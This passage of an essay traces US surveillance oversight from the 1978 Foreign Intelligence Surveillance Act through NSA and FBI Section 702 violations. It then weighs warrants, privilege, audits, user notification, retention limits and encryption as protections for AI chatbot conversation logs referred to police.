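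The Senate established a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House did the same in July 1977. Congress also spent two years working on a surveillance statute. The Senate committee's hearing record, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, includes statements from the CIA's director and the Secretary of Defense. President Carter signed the Act in October 1978.

One part of the Act closely matches the kind of surveillance done with the watch list. It requires a court order to intentionally target a known American in the United States and acquire the contents of his wire or radio messages. NSA could no longer justify searching for a protester's name by saying it was already collecting the traffic. It would have to convince a judge of the special court that the protester was probably acting for a foreign power, and the judge could not base that finding solely on speech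 or protest that the First Amendment protects.

The Act also requires minimization procedures, which restrict how long an agency can keep information about Americans and whom it can give it to. An agency must usually leave an American's name out of its reports unless the reader needs it to understand the intelligence. The agency may still give evidence of a crime to the police. The government must notify people before using the surveillance against them in court, and an official who deliberately breaks the Act can go to prison for five years.

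The court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change many others. The better argument for the court is that officials had to write applications at all, because few of the explanations that agencies gave for the names on the watch list would have been detailed enough for an application.

### Two failures before Section 702

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised NSA to intercept some Americans' international messages without court orders. The Church Committee had feared this kind of surveillance and had expected a statute to prevent it. The administration's lawyers argued that the President's war powers overrode the Act. A few members of the oversight committees knew about the programme but could not discuss it openly. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in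 December 2005. In 2008 Congress legalised much of the collection through Section 702. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the programme, as the telegraph companies had wanted for themselves in similar form in 1947.

The other failure involved a list of telephone numbers. NSA was collecting records of an enormous number of Americans' calls under orders from the special court, which allowed it to search them only for numbers it reasonably suspected of a connection with terrorism. In early 2009 the court learned that NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that test. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

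A court had imposed this standard, which was much more precise than anything on the 1967 watch list. NSA had described its practice to the court inaccurately for more than two years. The mistake came out after Justice Department lawyers questioned NSA about how the list worked, much as Petersen had questioned the FBI.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data have tested the newer rules most thoroughly. In October 2018 the special court found that the bureau's search rules violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The rules did not require agents to record why they expected a search for an American's information to find anything useful. In one 2017 case, the FBI searched the data for information on more than 70,000 people with access to its facilities, against the advice of its own lawyers.

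The bureau changed its rules, but the violations continued. Court documents released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. They included searches for:

- 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020
- 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate
- people connected with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, in more than 23,000 searches by one analyst.

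The last two resemble the watch list most closely, because the FBI was looking for foreign influence in both. The analyst who searched for the donors thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found only eight of the search terms had a close enough connection to such activity. The analyst studying the Capitol attack had no sign of foreign influence to begin with. General Yarborough's request to NSA in 1967 rested on much the same reasoning.

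Between 2021 and 2022 the FBI made some fairly simple changes to how its agents searched Section 702 data. The search system had included this data automatically, but agents now had to choose to include it. They also needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and had to write a justification before they could read the results. The FBI ran nearly 3 million searches for Americans in 2021, many of them for one hacking investigation. The number fell by about 96 per cent the next year and kept falling until 2024.

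The searches that remained were also more likely to follow the rules. In 2023 the court noted that Justice Department reviewers had found violations in fewer than 2 per cent of the searches they checked. Even after the changes, though, one FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about a police chief, and another searched for a US senator.

Congress made several of the changes permanent in 2024 and largely forbade searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The FBI argued that a warrant requirement would amount to a ban, because agents often search at an early stage, before they could show probable cause. Losing those searches would be a real drawback, particularly when the American is the likely victim of a foreign hacker. The proposal addressed some such cases with exceptions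 for emergencies, consent and certain cybersecurity searches.

The disagreement is older than Section 702. At the Church Committee's hearing on 6 November 1975, Attorney General Edward Levi defended passing on foreign intelligence without a warrant when it came from Americans' incidentally intercepted messages. Philip Heymann, a Harvard law professor, thought the government should need one. In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn took a similar view of searches. She ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data for information about the defendant, but she did not exclude the evidence.

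In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the widespread abuse had stopped. But the same review described a tool that let agents filter a target's messages for those exchanged with a particular American, without the system recording a search. The published search totals may therefore have been too low. The public could not check what the special court's judges thought of the FBI's recent conduct because the court's latest order was still secret.

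Some of the checks have also weakened. In 2025 the FBI closed the office that audited its surveillance, and President Trump removed three members of an independent privacy board, leaving the board unable to function normally. The rules worked best when the FBI's computers logged each search and lawyers from outside the bureau read the logs. That arrangement depends on the government continuing to pay people to look for its mistakes. The worst abuses also took years to expose, and the people whose names the FBI had searched for were usually not told.

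### Warrants and privilege for chat logs

Requiring a warrant for the text of every chat would have blocked more of the watch list than any other proposal, because the FBI could not have shown a judge probable cause for most of its 950 names. OpenAI already asks American police for a warrant, so the rule would mainly bind companies with looser policies and settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots.

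In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill requiring warrants for stored email, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, objected that it could not obtain warrants in its civil investigations, so it would have to get messages from the people it was investigating, who might have deleted them.

A warrant rule without exceptions would also stop a provider from reporting a user who was about to kill someone. A compromise would let the provider report the danger immediately but require the police to justify to a judge, within a few days, why they should keep the chat. California has a similar requirement for agencies that obtain data in an emergency. Judges would have more paperwork, but not much more at OpenAI's current rate of referrals.

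OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued since 2025 for a legal privilege like the one that covers conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could help people who confide in a chatbot because they cannot afford either. But it would have done almost nothing about the watch list, because a privilege mainly keeps conversations out of legal proceedings, and NSA had already forbidden other agencies to use its reports as evidence.

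A privilege could deprive a prosecutor of the best evidence of a planned murder. It might also prevent a family suing a chatbot company from seeing what the chatbot had told their son, and OpenAI itself would benefit in such lawsuits. Courts would also have to decide which chats deserved protection, since a person can ask for legal advice, a recipe and help with a threatening letter in one conversation. A narrow privilege for people seeking medical or legal help, with an exception for serious danger, would avoid some of these problems.

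### Criteria, counts and audits

Providers could publish their criteria for referring users to the police, a change that Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has supported. If the agencies had published their criteria for the watch list in 1967, the Secret Service would have had to defend listing people who posed no direct threat but might attend a demonstration. Congress could have objected to the criteria without knowing the names on the list. But publishing the criteria would not have revealed when an agency broke its own rule, as NSA did with messages between Americans.

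Detailed criteria might somewhat help a careful plotter. A company risks less with vague criteria, because it is hard to prove that the company has broken them.

Publishing counts is even easier. If NSA had published a yearly count of the Americans on its lists, the figure would have reached 600 by early 1973, and somebody in Congress would probably have asked who they were. The published totals of FBI searches prompted similar questions half a century later. OpenAI has begun to publish referral counts, but a useful report would also separate users from conversations and show how often the police found a real danger. For that, the company would need the police to report back, which they may not want to do. Counts can also mislead, as the FBI's did when filtering went unrecorded, and a company could feel pressure to make its total look suitably high or low.

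An outside audit would go further because the auditor could read the cases. In 1970, an auditor with access to NSA's files would have found reports without serial numbers and names listed without a stated reason. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent yearly audits. American law does not require an AI provider to let outsiders examine its referrals.

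The number of referrals is small enough to make this practical. Suppose a provider makes 800 a year, and 5 per cent of them clearly fail its own test. An auditor who read 60 chosen at random would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Dangerous users whom the reviewers had wrongly dismissed would be much harder to find, because they would be a handful among a far larger number of cases. The auditor would need to read some of those cases too, each of them another stranger's private conversation. It also matters who hires the auditor, because a company can replace one that finds too many mistakes.

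### Telling people afterwards

Notifying the targets would have exposed nearly every failure of the watch list, though only after the harm. If NSA had told a peace activist in 1968 that it had read his telegram, he could have complained to a newspaper, a senator or a judge. Halkin's lawsuit failed largely because the government did not have to tell her whether it had intercepted anything. In 1976 the Justice Department began notifying some of the people harmed by the FBI's COINTELPRO operations, but it apparently did not notify the people on the watch list.

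A law on chat logs could require the police or the provider to tell a user within 90 days of a referral, unless a judge allowed a delay. Canada's privacy law already requires companies to notify people after some emergency disclosures. In the United States, members of both parties have supported limits on the gag orders that stop providers from telling users about demands for their data. The House passed such a bill in 2022 and 2023, but it did not become law.

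Police have good reason to oppose automatic notice in some cases. A man who has threatened his former girlfriend may blame her when he learns that officers have been reading his chats. Notice could also distress someone already unwell. These risks justify letting a judge delay notice in particular cases, but not withholding it from a novelist whom the police cleared in an afternoon. Complaints from people who are notified would also help the provider, which otherwise has little way of discovering whom it reported by mistake.

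### Keeping less, or being unable to read it

Deleting telegrams sooner would have done little to protect people from the watch list, because NSA mostly searched new messages as they arrived and returned RCA's tapes on the day it borrowed them. Shorter retention would protect chat users more. Police can ask for years of chat logs at once, so deleting them after 30 days would remove most of what a warrant could reach.

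Many users would object to losing their old conversations, and safety staff want to follow dangerous behaviour over time. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. Deletion can also destroy evidence of a provider's own mistakes. A sensible rule might delete the conversation but keep a short record of who the provider disclosed it to and why. NSA kept neither the conversations nor such records from its drug work.

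Encryption that a provider cannot undo would have stopped SHAMROCK, because the telegraph companies would have had nothing readable to hand over. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has to process a question to answer it. One approach encrypts the stored chat history with a key that only the user holds. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that works this way. Another approach encrypts the history and also processes the question inside sealed hardware that the company's staff cannot inspect. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was working towards encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices.

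Police forces have long opposed this kind of encryption in messaging services because it blocks valid warrants as well as improper requests. It would also remove or limit human review. With no exception for such review, nobody at OpenAI could have read the messages of the man in Florida who planned to wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym. OpenAI plans to keep some human review by having automated systems look for serious dangers and send a few cases to a small team. That would protect most conversations from curious employees and broad court orders, but a provider that can still open some chats can also be pressured to open more.
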